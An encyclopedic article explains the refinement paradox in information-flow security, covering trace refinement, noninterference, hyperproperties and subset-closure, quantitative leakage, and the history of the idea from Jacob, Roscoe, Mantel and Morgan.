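# The refinement paradox in information-flow security

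## Specifications that leave choices open, and what it means to keep a secret

The refinement paradox is a problem in information-flow security, the part of computer science that studies what outsiders can infer about secret data from a system's visible behaviour. Engineers often start from a specification, which describes the behaviours a system may show, and refine it into a program that shows only some of them. Refinement preserves many guarantees, but a specification that keeps a secret can have a refinement that reveals it. Stating the problem exactly requires precise definitions of what it means for a program to refine a specification and for an observer to learn nothing.

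### Specifications as sets of traces

A trace is the sequence of states or events in one run of a system. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as a non-empty set of infinite traces, and treats a run that stops as repeating its last state for ever. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) uses finite sequences of events. Its running example specifies three events, each of which may happen at most once, in any order. This allows sixteen traces: the empty one, three with one event, six with two events and six with all three. A system obeys the specification if it produces only traces from this set, even if it doesn't produce all of them.

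Such a specification contains nondeterminism, meaning points at which it allows more than one outcome. Someone or something must settle each of these open choices before a system can run.

In *Programming from Specifications*, a textbook on deriving programs by calculation, Morgan treats a specification as a contract between a client and a programmer. The client wants more accurate results in more situations, while the programmer wants leeway in how to produce them. The client grants this leeway by leaving choices open, usually because the client does not care which option the programmer picks. For instance, a client who needs a queue can specify the order in which items come out and let the programmer decide whether to store them in an array or a linked list.

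Other choices stay open because the designer cannot predict them. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of a multicore operating system in which any ready thread may take the next step, with no rule for picking one.

Refinement replaces a specification by a more definite one. If Tr(S) stands for the set of traces of S, then an implementation I refines a specification S when

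Tr(I) ⊆ Tr(S),

that is, when every trace of the implementation is a trace of the specification. The implementation may drop behaviours but may not add any. Very little mathematics is needed for this: Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, define both the correctness of a program and refinement with the ordinary subset relation. Some extra machinery comes in when the two descriptions use different vocabularies, as when the specification speaks of a queue and the program of array cells. Programmers then supply a function that translates each concrete trace into an abstract one, and they check inclusion after the translation.

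In Morgan's square-root example of refinement, the specification is "make y a square root of x, provided x is not negative". If x is 9, a run may end with y = 3 or y = −3. A first refinement requires the non-negative root, which removes the runs ending in −3. A second replaces that requirement with the command `y := √x`, which a computer can execute if the programming language has a square-root operation. Otherwise, further refinements must introduce a loop that searches for the root.

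Less obviously, the specification also places no requirements on what a program does with negative inputs. If x = −9, the program may set y to anything or even run forever. A version that sets y to 0 whenever x is negative is therefore also a refinement.

Some contracts are impossible to satisfy. A contract that demands a real square root for every x has no acceptable run when x is −9, because −9 has no real square root. Checking inclusion alone would not catch the mistake, since the empty set is a subset of every set. Morgan calls such contracts infeasible and gives a separate test for them, while Clarkson and Schneider's definition excludes only systems with no runs at all.

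*How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) explains two properties that make refinement useful on large projects. Refinement is transitive, so refining a program and then refining the result still gives a refinement of the original. It is also monotonic, so refining one component refines the whole program that contains it, and colleagues need not redo their work. Sun and colleagues report that engineers have used refinement to verify operating-system kernels, file systems and the hypervisors that keep cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

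### High, low and an observer who has read the program

Information-flow researchers usually divide a system's data and events into high ones, which are secret, and low ones, which the observer can see. Real policies may have many levels, but two are enough to state the problem. In Mantel's event model, the observer sees a trace with its high events deleted. If the system performs a low event, then a high event, then another low event, the observer sees the two low events with no gap between them.

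*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) gives a compact notation for programs with variables. The variable v is visible and h is hidden. The command `v := E` sets v to the value of the expression E, and `v :∈ T` sets v to any value in the set T. The second command expresses an open choice as program text, so specifications and programs can share one language.

The observer knows the text of the program, or the specification, and lacks only the values of the hidden variables. What the observer learns from seeing v therefore depends on the program. Suppose v ends up as 1. If the program was `v := 1`, the observer has learned nothing about h. If it was `v := h mod 2`, the observer now knows that h is odd, and if it was `v := h`, the observer knows h itself. Chong and Guo (2024) describe knowledge of the code as the usual assumption in their lecture notes, *Language-Based Security*. The assumption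 is cautious because a program that keeps its secret from someone who has read it also keeps the secret from someone who has not.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) gives the standard definition of secrecy for deterministic systems. Its model is a machine that accepts commands from several users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, noninterference holds if, for every sequence of commands, deleting all of the first group's commands does not change the output that each member of the second group gets after the sequence.

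In one of their examples, a set of commands can create, change or delete a file, and these commands do not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, the machine must keep reporting to that user that it does not exist, even after someone else has created it.

For a deterministic program the same idea takes a shorter form. Any two runs that start with the same value of v must also end with the same value of v, however much their values of h differ. The program `v := 0` passes. The program

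`if h > 0 then v := 1 else v := 0`

fails, because a run with h = 5 ends with v = 1 and a run with h = −5 ends with v = 0. No command here copies h into v, but the observer still learns whether h is positive. The failure only shows when one compares runs, since each run by itself is unremarkable. Noninterference is thus a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of a system's traces.

This definition is too strict once a program contains open choices. Dardinier and Müller (2023), in *Hyper Hoare Logic*, give a two-line example, which in the present notation reads

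`y :∈ ℤ; v := h + y`

where ℤ is the set of all whole numbers and y is hidden along with h. Two runs with the same starting values can end with different values of v, simply because y came out differently, so the program fails the deterministic test. Yet no observation rules out any secret. If v is 10, then h may be 3 with y = 7, or 5 with y = 5, and the same goes for every other whole number.

The definition for nondeterministic systems therefore allows visible results to vary and asks whether the variation excludes any secret:

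For every run of the system and every other possible secret, some run with that secret looks the same to the low observer.

The literature calls this generalized noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider define a set of traces T as satisfying it if, for any traces t₁ and t₂ in T, there is a trace t₃ in T with the high inputs of t₁ and the low events of t₂. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) states the condition from the observer's side, requiring that every low observation be compatible with every possible high input.

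A program can include some randomness and still fail the condition. Let h be 0 or 1, and let the program be `y :∈ {0, 1}; v := h + y`, again with y hidden. An observer who sees v = 1 cannot tell whether h or y supplied the 1. But v = 0 occurs only when h is 0, and v = 2 only when h is 1, so two of the four possible runs reveal the secret.

The plain command `v :∈ {0, 1}` satisfies the condition because all four combinations of v and h are acceptable runs. For deterministic programs, the condition is equivalent to the earlier definition, because each secret then has only one run for a given starting value of v, and that run has to be the one that looks the same.

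Researchers use several other definitions for nondeterministic systems and have not agreed on a standard one. Some are stricter about what may vary, and some account for probabilities.

### How many bits an observation reveals

Generalized noninterference depends on which secrets remain possible, not on how likely they are. A program that displays a secret bit correctly 99 times in 100, and the opposite bit otherwise, satisfies the definition because either display can occur with either secret. Yet an observer who sees a 1 has strong evidence that the secret is 1. Chong and Guo give this kind of case as the reason for definitions that use probabilities.

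Mutual information puts a number on such leaks. It is the average number of bits that an observation reveals about a secret: the observer's uncertainty beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The toss of a fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely values carries two. In symbols,

I(h; v) = H(h) − H(h | v),

where H(h) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values x of h, and H(h | v) is the average uncertainty about h once v is known.

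Suppose h is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the program is `v := h mod 2`. The observer starts with two bits of uncertainty. Seeing v = 0 leaves 0 and 2 as candidates, and seeing v = 1 leaves 1 and 3. Either way one bit of uncertainty remains, so the observer has learned one bit.

The same arithmetic works for larger secrets. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, gives figures for a hidden 32-bit number whose values are all equally likely. The table below lists those figures and adds the parity program.

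| Program | Bits revealed | Bits still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| `v := 0` | 0 | 32 |
| `v := h mod 2` | 1 | 31 |
| v receives the last five bits of h | 5 | 27 |
| `v := h` | 32 | 0 |

For deterministic programs like these, the leak is zero exactly when the program satisfies noninterference. The measure also distinguishes programs that a yes-or-no definition treats alike or classifies oddly. If the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the program that displays it correctly 99 times in 100 reveals about 0.92 bits, although it passes generalized noninterference. The program `y :∈ {0, 1}; v := h + y` fails generalized noninterference, but it reveals only half a bit on average when h and y are both decided by fair coins.

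Mutual information is an average, so it can understate the danger of a leak. The Aarhus slides reproduce an example from Geoffrey Smith in which a program copies the secret h into v when h is divisible by 8, and sets v to 1 otherwise. For a 32-bit secret, this reveals about 4.2 bits on average, less than a program that always reveals the last five bits. But one time in eight, the first program reveals the entire secret, while an observer who knows only the last five bits still has about 134 million candidates.

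The calculation also needs a probability for every outcome, but `v :∈ T` gives only the values that v may take. It doesn't specify how often each value occurs or whether that frequency may vary with h. Mutual information therefore has no definite value until someone decides how v is chosen.

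## How a secure specification can have a leaking implementation

Suppose the visible variable v and the hidden variable h take their values from the same set T. The command `v :∈ T` allows v to take any value in T, including the value of h, so an implementer may replace the command with `v := h`. The specification reveals nothing about h, because every value of v can occur with every value of h, but the implementation reveals h completely. Morgan uses this replacement as a minimal example of the refinement paradox.

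When T is {0, 1}, each run can be written as a pair, with the value of h first and the final value of v second. The specification allows (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The implementation `v := h` is a refinement because it allows only (0, 0) and (1, 1), both of which the specification allows. But an observer who has read the program and sees v = 1 knows that h is 1, because the run (0, 1) can no longer happen.

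Testing the implementation against the specification would not expose the leak, because every run ends with a permitted value in v. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) considers a malicious developer who exploits a weakness in a specification to plant a trap, yet still delivers a machine-checked proof that the program complies. A developer who wrote `v := h` could supply a correct proof of this kind.

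Honest programmers can make the same kind of choice. Suppose a specification lets a newly allocated block of memory start with any contents. A programmer who saves time by not clearing the block obeys the specification. If the block last held another user's password, the new owner can read that password.

### How many refinements leak

Suppose that T has n values and the implementer computes v from h by some function. There are nⁿ such functions, since each of the n secrets can be given any of n outputs, and all are legal refinements of `v :∈ T`. A function that gives two secrets different outputs leaks, because seeing one of those outputs rules out the secret that gives the other. Only the n constant functions, which ignore h, reveal nothing.

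For n = 2 the four refinements are `v := 0`, `v := 1`, `v := h` and `v := 1 − h`. The last one also leaks `h`, since an observer who knows the program can flip the bit back.

| Values in T | Functions of h | Reveal nothing | Always reveal h exactly | Leak in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 24 | 228 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 10 | 3,628,800 | 9,996,371,190 |

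An implementation may also leave part of the choice open, allowing a non-empty set of outputs for each secret. It satisfies generalized noninterference only if that set is the same for every secret. For n = 2, three of the nine possible refinements are secure. For n = 10, 1,023 of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ are secure.

Programmers do not pick programs at random, so these fractions are not the chances that a real implementation is safe. One of the most natural ways to implement `v :∈ T` is to set v to a constant, which reveals nothing about the secret. But a proof of refinement is very weak evidence of secrecy when nearly all the functions that refine the specification leak.

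The worst-case leak can be calculated before anyone decides how to choose v. McIver and Morgan (2003), in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, take the largest leak over all ways of choosing v and all initial probability distributions of the secret h. If v can be chosen freely, this maximum is log₂ of the number of values that h or v can take, whichever number is smaller. A one-bit v can therefore reveal at most one bit of a 32-bit secret in a single run, while a 32-bit v can reveal all of it.

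An implementer can also destroy a secret by fixing its value where the specification left it open. Morgan (2009) describes a refinement that reduces a secret's possible values from two to one. In the notation used here, `h :∈ {0, 1}` becomes `h := 0`. Anyone who has read the second program knows h without seeing any output. Generalized noninterference does not rule this out, because it compares what an observer could see under different possible secrets, and only one is left. Morgan still treats the change as a loss of security, reasoning that something with only one possible value is no longer a secret.

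### An ordering rule that reveals a secret event

In the examples so far, the implementer reads the secret or fixes its value. Mantel shows that a simple rule about the order of events can also cause a leak. He starts from the sixteen-trace specification described earlier, which has two low events, l₁ and l₂, and one high event, h. A designer then adds the rule that l₂ may happen only after l₁ or h.

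A delivery firm might reasonably adopt such a rule. Let l₁ be the arrival of an ordinary order, h the arrival of a confidential order, and l₂ the departure of the van. The rule then means that the van leaves only when there is something to deliver. Suppose a neighbour can see ordinary orders and the van, but not confidential orders. If the van leaves before any ordinary order has arrived, the neighbour can conclude that a confidential order came in.

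The rule removes the five traces that begin with l₂ and leaves eleven. The table sorts the traces by what the low observer sees after the high event is deleted.

| What the observer sees | Traces in the specification | Traces under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| l₁ only | 3 | 3 |
| l₁, then l₂ | 4 | 4 |
| l₂ only | 3 | 1 |
| l₂, then l₁ | 4 | 1 |

In the specification, each of these observations can occur with or without h. Under the rule, only the trace h, l₂ produces the observation l₂, and only h, l₂, l₁ produces l₂ followed by l₁, so an observer who sees either one can conclude that h happened. If l₁ comes first, the observer learns nothing about h, because the rule removed none of those traces.

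Mantel tests the example against the perfect security property, which has two requirements. First, deleting the high events from a possible trace must leave a possible trace, so that the observer cannot conclude that a high event happened. Second, if a high event could happen at some point, inserting it there must not prevent any low events that could otherwise have followed, so that the observer cannot conclude that it did not happen. The original specification meets both requirements. The refined system violates the first because it allows h followed by l₂ but not l₂ alone.

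A stricter rule would restore secrecy. If l₂ may happen only after l₁, nine traces remain, and everything the observer might see is again possible both with and without h. The nine traces are a subset of the eleven, which are a subset of the sixteen, so a designer who adopted the two rules in turn would make a legal refinement each time while going from a secure system to a leaking one and back to a secure one. Under the stricter rule, however, the van can no longer set out for a confidential order until an ordinary order arrives. Mantel's remedy is a set of refinement operators that make such adjustments systematically.

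Removing a single trace can create a leak. In an example from *Applying Doubly Labeled Transition Systems to the Refinement Paradox* (Bibighaus, 2005), a system performs one of two low events, a or b, and may perform a high event h first. The refined system can no longer perform b unless h has happened, so seeing b reveals that h has happened. The original system satisfies three published definitions of security, and the refined one satisfies none of them. The refined system counts as a refinement under both trace inclusion and simulation, a stricter relation that compares the two systems step by step.

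### The cost for layered development

According to Bibighaus, developers must build a system in layers to earn the top ratings under the Orange Book and the Common Criteria, two standards for evaluating computer security. They write a formal security model, then a top-level specification, then a detailed specification, and finally the code. They show that each layer is an instance of the one above it.

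Because refinement does not preserve secrecy, a proof about the model does not cover the code, and developers must prove secrecy again at every layer. Bibighaus concludes that, in the practice of the time, there was little point in writing abstract models for systems with information-flow requirements. Mantel reached a similar view in 2001, judging that repeated proofs took too much work and that the only feasible approach was to check information flow at the very end. By then developers have made the design decisions, and blocking the leaks may leave a system too restricted to use.

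Bibighaus counts covert channels, which are information flows that the security policy does not allow, among the practical forms of the paradox. In one well-known channel, a high user moves the arm of a disk drive by reading files stored in different places. A low user then requests a file and times the disk's response. The delay depends on where the arm was, so the high user can send a message by choosing which files to read.

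The disk arm is a case of the refinement paradox in the strict sense if the specification's traces record response times and allow any delay. The disk's designer has then settled an open choice in a way that depends on high activity, just as `v := h` does. If the traces omit time, the disk arm is not a strict case, because the low user is observing something the specification never described. A proof of secrecy for that specification would not have covered delays. Jaeger and Hardin point out that formal refinement normally compares only inputs and outputs, and they give execution time as an example of what it leaves out.

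### Jacob's work on shared systems

Jeremy Jacob approached the problem in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *On shared systems* (Jacob, 1987), which studies refinement and security in systems that several people use at once. His work on refinement sets out when one shared system is a suitable replacement for another, with one answer for users who cooperate and another for users who act independently.

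Jacob sought to measure the information that flows through a shared system. He represented a system's security by what he called an inference function, and he used these functions to define several security properties. He also ordered systems by the relation "at least as secure as". Ordering systems by security need not agree with ordering them by refinement, and the paradox consists of the cases where they disagree. For example, `v := h` refines `v :∈ T` but is less secure.

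The thesis generalises inference functions to "security specifications", which state how secure a shared system should be. Jacob indicated how to derive implementations from these specifications in some cases. "Security Specifications" is also the title of his paper at the 1988 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. dblp lists the paper in a session on formal security models.

At the next year's symposium Jacob presented *On the derivation of secure components*, which later researchers usually credit with identifying the problem. Jacob gives two theorems on deriving secure implementations from specifications and warns that results for systems with two users may not extend to systems with many. The warning applies to the small examples above, which have only one source of secrets and one observer.

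Mantel reports that Jacob's 1989 paper discussed the failure of refinement to preserve information-flow properties, and that it defined refinement as trace inclusion, as Mantel does. Bibighaus says Jacob was the first to identify the paradox and found it in the refinement relation of CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that communicate with one another.

### Where the name came from

Specialists knew about the problem before it was called the refinement paradox. Graham-Cumming and Sanders wrote in *On the refinement of non-interference* (1991) that functional refinement was already known not to preserve a system's security properties. They proposed a method for preserving security under refinement, but their summary of the work does not mention a paradox.

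The word "paradox" seems to come from A. W. Roscoe, a computer scientist at Oxford. In *CSP and determinism in security modelling* (1995), he called it "paradoxical" that refinement does not preserve certain security properties. Bibighaus cites this paper as the source of the name. By 2003, McIver and Morgan wrote of the "so-called" refinement paradox, which suggests that the phrase was already in use.

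Morgan then made the paradox a central problem in his work on programs with hidden variables. Morgan (2006) set out to solve it with a form of refinement that never reduces an observer's ignorance, and he gave a fuller treatment a year later. Morgan cites Jacob when he discusses the paradox, but Guttman notes in *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example* that Jacob did not use the term. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still uses it for the failure of refinement to preserve noninterference.

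Some people who use the name don't think it describes a real paradox. McIver and Morgan report that Roscoe thought it would take considerable sophistry to call a process secure if it may behave as though it were insecure. On this view, `v :∈ T` was never secure, because it always allowed copying h into v. It is also insecure by McIver and Morgan's worst-case measure, which is zero only for programs that cannot leak however the choice is made.

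McIver and Morgan also deny that it is contradictory for refinement to lose a desirable property. They compare secrecy with speed, which ordinary refinement does not preserve either. A program that sorts a list in a second and one that takes a year can both be correct refinements of the same specification.

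## Why security does not carry over when other properties do

Most requirements that engineers prove about a specification automatically hold for every refinement of it. The proof takes two lines, but it relies on a feature of those requirements that secrecy lacks.

### Requirements on single runs

Clarkson and Schneider call a set of traces a trace property. A system satisfies a requirement when all of its traces are in the set of traces that the requirement permits. One of their examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. An engineer can check each trace separately for a file read followed by a network write.

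The rule is a safety property, which means that any violation happens at a definite point in the run and nothing that happens later can undo it. Suppose a specification S satisfies the rule and an implementation I refines S. Then

Tr(I) ⊆ Tr(S), because I refines S, and

Tr(S) ⊆ P, because S satisfies the rule.

So Tr(I) ⊆ P, and the implementation satisfies the rule too. The same argument applies to liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually, such as a response to every request.

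Mantel points out that the proof works because "satisfies" and "refines" both mean "is a subset of", and a subset of a subset is again a subset. Generalized noninterference is different because it requires certain traces to be present. If each trace of `v :∈ {0, 1}` is written as (secret, visible result), the trace (1, 1) hides the secret only as long as (0, 1) is also possible. A developer who refines the specification may remove (0, 1), and (1, 1) then reveals the secret even though that trace has not changed.

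There is no set P of traces such that a system satisfies generalized noninterference exactly when all its traces lie in P. If there were, P would have to contain all four traces of `v :∈ {0, 1}`, because that program is secure. But then `v := h` would wrongly count as secure too, because its two traces are among those four.

### Hyperproperties and subset-closure

To express such requirements, Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. They model a system as its set of traces, so a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems. A system with trace set T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, and it satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H. Any trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

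A hyperproperty is subset-closed if removing traces from an acceptable set always leaves an acceptable set. In symbols,

if T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ∈ H.

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) gives an example with three traces. A hyperproperty that contains only the sets {t₁} and {t₂, t₃} is not subset-closed, because it does not contain {t₂}, which is a subset of {t₂, t₃}. Adding {t₂}, {t₃} and the empty set makes it subset-closed.

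Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties. If a hyperproperty H is subset-closed and a specification satisfies it, then by definition so does every refinement. If H is not subset-closed, some set T satisfies H but has a subset T′ that does not. A developer who receives T as a specification can then deliver T′ as a legal refinement.

A property can depend on several runs and still survive refinement. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system must never output all k shares, even across many runs. Checking this may require looking at k runs together, but refinement preserves the property because removing runs cannot reveal more shares.

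Refinement can also break policies that have nothing to do with secrecy, such as a one-second limit on the mean response time over all of a system's runs. Suppose a specification allows two runs, each with one request, and the responses take 0.4 and 1.4 seconds. The mean is 0.9 seconds, so the specification complies. An implementation that always takes the slow run is a refinement, but its mean is 1.4 seconds. A limit on the mean within each run would be a trace property, so refinement would preserve it.

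### "For all" and "there exists"

The logical form of a requirement often shows whether it is subset-closed. Noninterference for deterministic programs has the form "for all pairs", because any two traces that start with the same v must end with the same v. Generalized noninterference adds "there exists", because for any traces t₁ and t₂ there must exist a trace t₃ with the secret of t₁ and the visible events of t₂.

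*Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) uses the same division, writing noninterference as ∀∀ and classifying generalized noninterference as ∀\*∃\*. A system violates the ∀∀ form only if it contains two traces that disagree. Deleting traces cannot create such a pair, but it can remove the trace t₃ that generalized noninterference requires.

The four traces of `v :∈ {0, 1}` are enough to test both forms. They have fifteen non-empty subsets, and the table shows how many satisfy each requirement, assuming v starts with the same value in every run.

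| Traces kept | Sets of this size | Satisfy generalized noninterference | Satisfy the all-pairs form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The full set satisfies generalized noninterference, but deleting any one trace breaks it. For example, without (0, 1), the traces (0, 0) and (1, 1) no longer have the t₃ they require. Deleting (1, 1) as well restores security by leaving `v := 0`, but deleting (1, 0) instead leaves `v := h`, which still leaks. Sets with only one secret value also pass, because there is no other secret to compare it with.

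The all-pairs form behaves more simply. The full set fails it because (0, 0) and (0, 1) end with different values of v. Two of the two-trace sets pass, the one where v is always 0 and the one where v is always 1. Deleting a trace from either leaves a set that also passes.

*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends this to requirements with any number of quantifiers. Refinement preserves a requirement if every quantifier is "for all". If any quantifier is "there exists", the requirement is guaranteed in general to carry over only between equivalent systems, where the refinement has removed no traces. Some requirements with "there exists" still survive refinement. For example, "for every trace there exists a trace with the same final state" holds after any deletion, because each remaining trace can serve as its own witness.

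These two forms also explain why some papers describe noninterference as preserved and others do not. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) gives noninterference, in its all-pairs form, as an example of a subset-closed hyperproperty, so a correct compiler preserves it when the source and target traces are identical. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) uses possibilistic noninterference, which contains "there exists", to show that trace refinement is unsound in general.

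Secrecy would survive refinement if the all-pairs form were used everywhere, but the initial specification would have to satisfy that form, and `v :∈ {0, 1}` does not. *Whither Programs as Specifications* observes that developers find nondeterminism useful for abstraction and underspecification in the intermediate steps, so suitable specifications may be hard to find.

Clarkson and Schneider also prove that possibilistic information-flow policies are liveness hyperproperties. This means a designer can always extend a finite collection of partial runs, however revealing, to a system that satisfies the policy. For example, adding the traces (0, 1) and (1, 0) makes `v := h` secure. Refinement cannot add these traces because it only removes traces.

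### Whether the result is a paradox

Jaeger and Hardin suggest that "refinement paradox" may be an overstatement. Their simplest example is an operation that returns true or false, with no rule for choosing between them. A malicious refinement copies a private key into a hidden variable and reveals one binary digit per call, returning true for 0 and false for 1. If the key is 13, which is 1101 in binary, four calls return false, true, false and false, revealing the key from its last digit to its first.

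One proposed reason not to be surprised that refinement can fail to preserve confidentiality is that refinement concerns what a system computes, while confidentiality concerns how the system computes it. On this account, confidentiality requires a program to produce its result without depending on the confidential value.

This argument does not fit noninterference very well. Two programs with the same traces either both satisfy noninterference or both violate it, however they work internally. The program `v := h − h` uses the secret h but reveals nothing, since v is always 0. Noninterference depends on which visible results can occur with which secrets, and that is part of what the program computes.

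Another of Jaeger and Hardin's examples contains leaks of both kinds. A login manager must return a list of user accounts, but the specification leaves their order open. A malicious developer can make it return the list in ascending order if the administrator's password is below a chosen guess, and in descending order otherwise. With at least two accounts, someone who can keep adjusting the guess can find the password by binary search, which takes 32 calls for a password stored as a 32-bit number.

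Jaeger and Hardin block this leak by requiring the list to be a fixed function of the set of accounts. The developer can still make the program wait less time when the password is below the guess. This delay is part of how the program produces its answer, unlike the order of the list, which was part of the answer itself.

Their other reason, which is more convincing, is that refinement is meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes (T ⊆ P), whereas secrecy is a property *of* the specification (T ∈ H). The specification `v :∈ {0, 1}` does not require the implementer to protect h. It is secure only because of the full range of behaviour it happens to allow, and the implementer is not required to keep that range.

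A specification that only lists permitted traces cannot express generalized noninterference, since no set P captures it. The client was therefore not necessarily careless in leaving secrecy out. A client who wants both secrecy and freedom for the implementer needs another way to ask for them.

Clarkson and Schneider's example also makes "paradox" look less apt. Their system nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. It satisfies the policy that possible outputs are independent of secrets, although its description includes the option of printing the secret. Because h is either 0 or 1, that option adds no new traces, so a definition based only on the set of traces cannot distinguish this system from one without that option. Roscoe's remark about sophistry applies especially to this kind of system.

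### Data that the specification leaves out

Jaeger and Hardin also construct a counterpart of the paradox in Coq, a tool for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. Coq has no built-in notion of refinement, so the problem is not limited to methods that have one.

The specification describes a type B with two elements, "true" and "false", and a relation that defines when two elements of B count as equal. It requires true and false to be unequal and every element to be equal to one of them. It also requires a function from B to B but leaves open which one. The obvious implementation uses ordinary truth values, which allows only four functions: always return false, always return true, return the input unchanged, or negate it.

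The devious implementation uses the natural numbers instead, with even numbers standing for false and odd numbers for true. Two numbers count as equal if their sum is even. This meets every requirement, but there are now many ways to write "true", and the choice among them can carry information. The function halves its input, rounds down, and uses the remainder when the result is divided by 4 to decide how to behave.

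| Numbers used for false and true | Result for false | Result for true | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | false | false | always false |
| 2 and 3 | true | true | always true |
| 4 and 5 | false | true | leave unchanged |
| 6 and 7 | true | false | negate |

The pattern repeats from 8 onwards. Someone who knows only the specification would treat 1 and 3 as the same value, yet the function returns false for 1 and true for 3. A malicious developer can therefore store data in the choice of number and use it later to alter results.

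Adding a requirement that equal inputs give equal results would rule out this particular function. The original specification does not include one, and a designer who thinks of B as ordinary truth values could easily overlook the need for it.

Lamport and Schneider describe a related difficulty that affects even the all-pairs form. Suppose a specification describes the characters on a screen, while the implementation describes pixels. To compare them, an engineer translates pixels into characters. Refinement then preserves the all-pairs requirement for the translated runs, but that requirement may no longer be useful. If the program makes a letter slightly brighter when a secret bit is 1, the translated runs are identical, but a viewer can still read the bit. The specification classified all its variables as secret or public, but brightness was not one of them.

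### What the objection leaves unsolved

Even if no one should have expected refinement to preserve secrecy, developers still have to prove secrecy again at every layer. A trace property needs only one proof, about the security model, which carries down to the code. Strictly speaking, only the secrecy proof about the code is necessary. Code can leak even when its design is secure, and Mantel's delivery example showed that a leaking design can have a secure refinement. Developers may find problems through the earlier proofs, but they still need the final one, which has to deal with all the detail of the code that they use stepwise development to avoid.

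Ryan (2001), in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, considers accepting that refinement does not preserve security. He calls this conclusion "distinctly depressing" because it would rule out step-by-step development and verification. His alternatives are to change the definition of security, change the definition of refinement, or prove extra conditions at each step.

Ordinary engineering decisions can cause the problem without any malicious developer. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) examines a program whose threads share a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first. If each stack operation happens in one indivisible step, no rule for scheduling the threads can force a particular low variable to equal the secret in every run. Replacing the stack with a published concurrent version that refines it preserves the program's safety properties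 but not its noninterference.

Hardware designers face the same difficulty. A processor's specification often lets the designer decide after which instruction the processor responds to an interrupt, a signal that it needs to handle. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) describes a processor that responds immediately if and only if a secret bit is set. The specification permits the timing of each response, so the processor refines it, but anyone who can see the timing learns the bit.

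Jaeger and Hardin have doubts about the name "refinement paradox", but they do not recommend relying on refinement proofs for confidentiality. They advise developers to add other methods, such as analysing which results depend on which data or checking noninterference directly.

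## Who makes the open choice, and what they know

The command `v :∈ {0, 1}` allows two values for v but does not specify who or what picks one. A programmer may fix the value while writing the code. Alternatively, a scheduler (the part of an operating system that decides which process runs next), a user, a random-number generator or a trained machine-learning system may pick it during the run. Most formal notations use one symbol for all these cases, though they are not equally safe. Whether v reveals the secret h depends largely on whether the chooser has access to h.

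McIver and Morgan compare two specifications:

- Set v to 0 in every run, or set v to 1 in every run.
- In each run, set v to either 0 or 1.

Under the first, a single decision covers all runs, so v cannot vary with h. The second allows a new decision on each run, so v can copy h. If a fair coin determines h, the probability that v equals h is exactly one half under the first specification, but can be anything from 0 (`v := 1 − h`) to 1 (`v := h`) under the second. The two specifications are identical in the usual mathematical models of programs. This is harmless in everyday programming, but McIver and Morgan trace the refinement paradox to it.

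### Choices to remove and choices to keep

Jan Jürjens, a computer scientist who works on secure software design, separates two kinds of nondeterminism. Underspecification leaves a decision to the implementer, who can make it once and for all. Required unpredictability protects a secret, so the implementation must preserve it. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement*, Heisel, Pfitzmann and Santen agree with Jürjens's view that formal definitions of security had blurred the two kinds and that this confusion caused anomalies in the resulting theories.

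In the German lecture slides *Sichere Evolution für verteilte Software-Systeme*, Jürjens describes an online customer account with a confidential balance. When the balance reaches 1,000, the account moves to a state with extra service. A public method returns true in that state and false otherwise, so anyone who calls it learns whether the balance has reached 1,000.

Suppose the specification instead has the method return a random truth value in both states. Under ordinary refinement, a programmer may replace the random value with "true" in one state and "false" in the other, which brings back the leak. Jürjens's specification method keeps the two kinds of nondeterminism apart, so the leaking version does not count as a refinement. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, published a similar approach for diagrams of the messages that parts of a system exchange.

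The distinction explains only part of the problem. The account would be just as secure if the method always returned "true", so secrecy requires only that the answer not depend on the balance, not that it be unpredictable. A rule that refinement must preserve the random value blocks the leak, but it also blocks the harmless constant.

Heisel and colleagues have a different reservation. In the definition of secrecy that Jürjens uses, an observer learns a secret either completely or not at all. His results on refinement therefore do not cover an observer who learns that one value is more likely than another, or implicit flows, in which a program reveals something about h without copying it.

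### A random key

Encryption fits Jürjens's second category much better. In the simplest scheme, the sender combines a secret bit h with a random key bit k:

`k :∈ {0, 1}; v := h xor k`

Xor gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The observer sees v but not k, while the receiver knows k and recovers h by computing v xor k. Either value of v can occur with either value of h, so the specification satisfies generalized noninterference.

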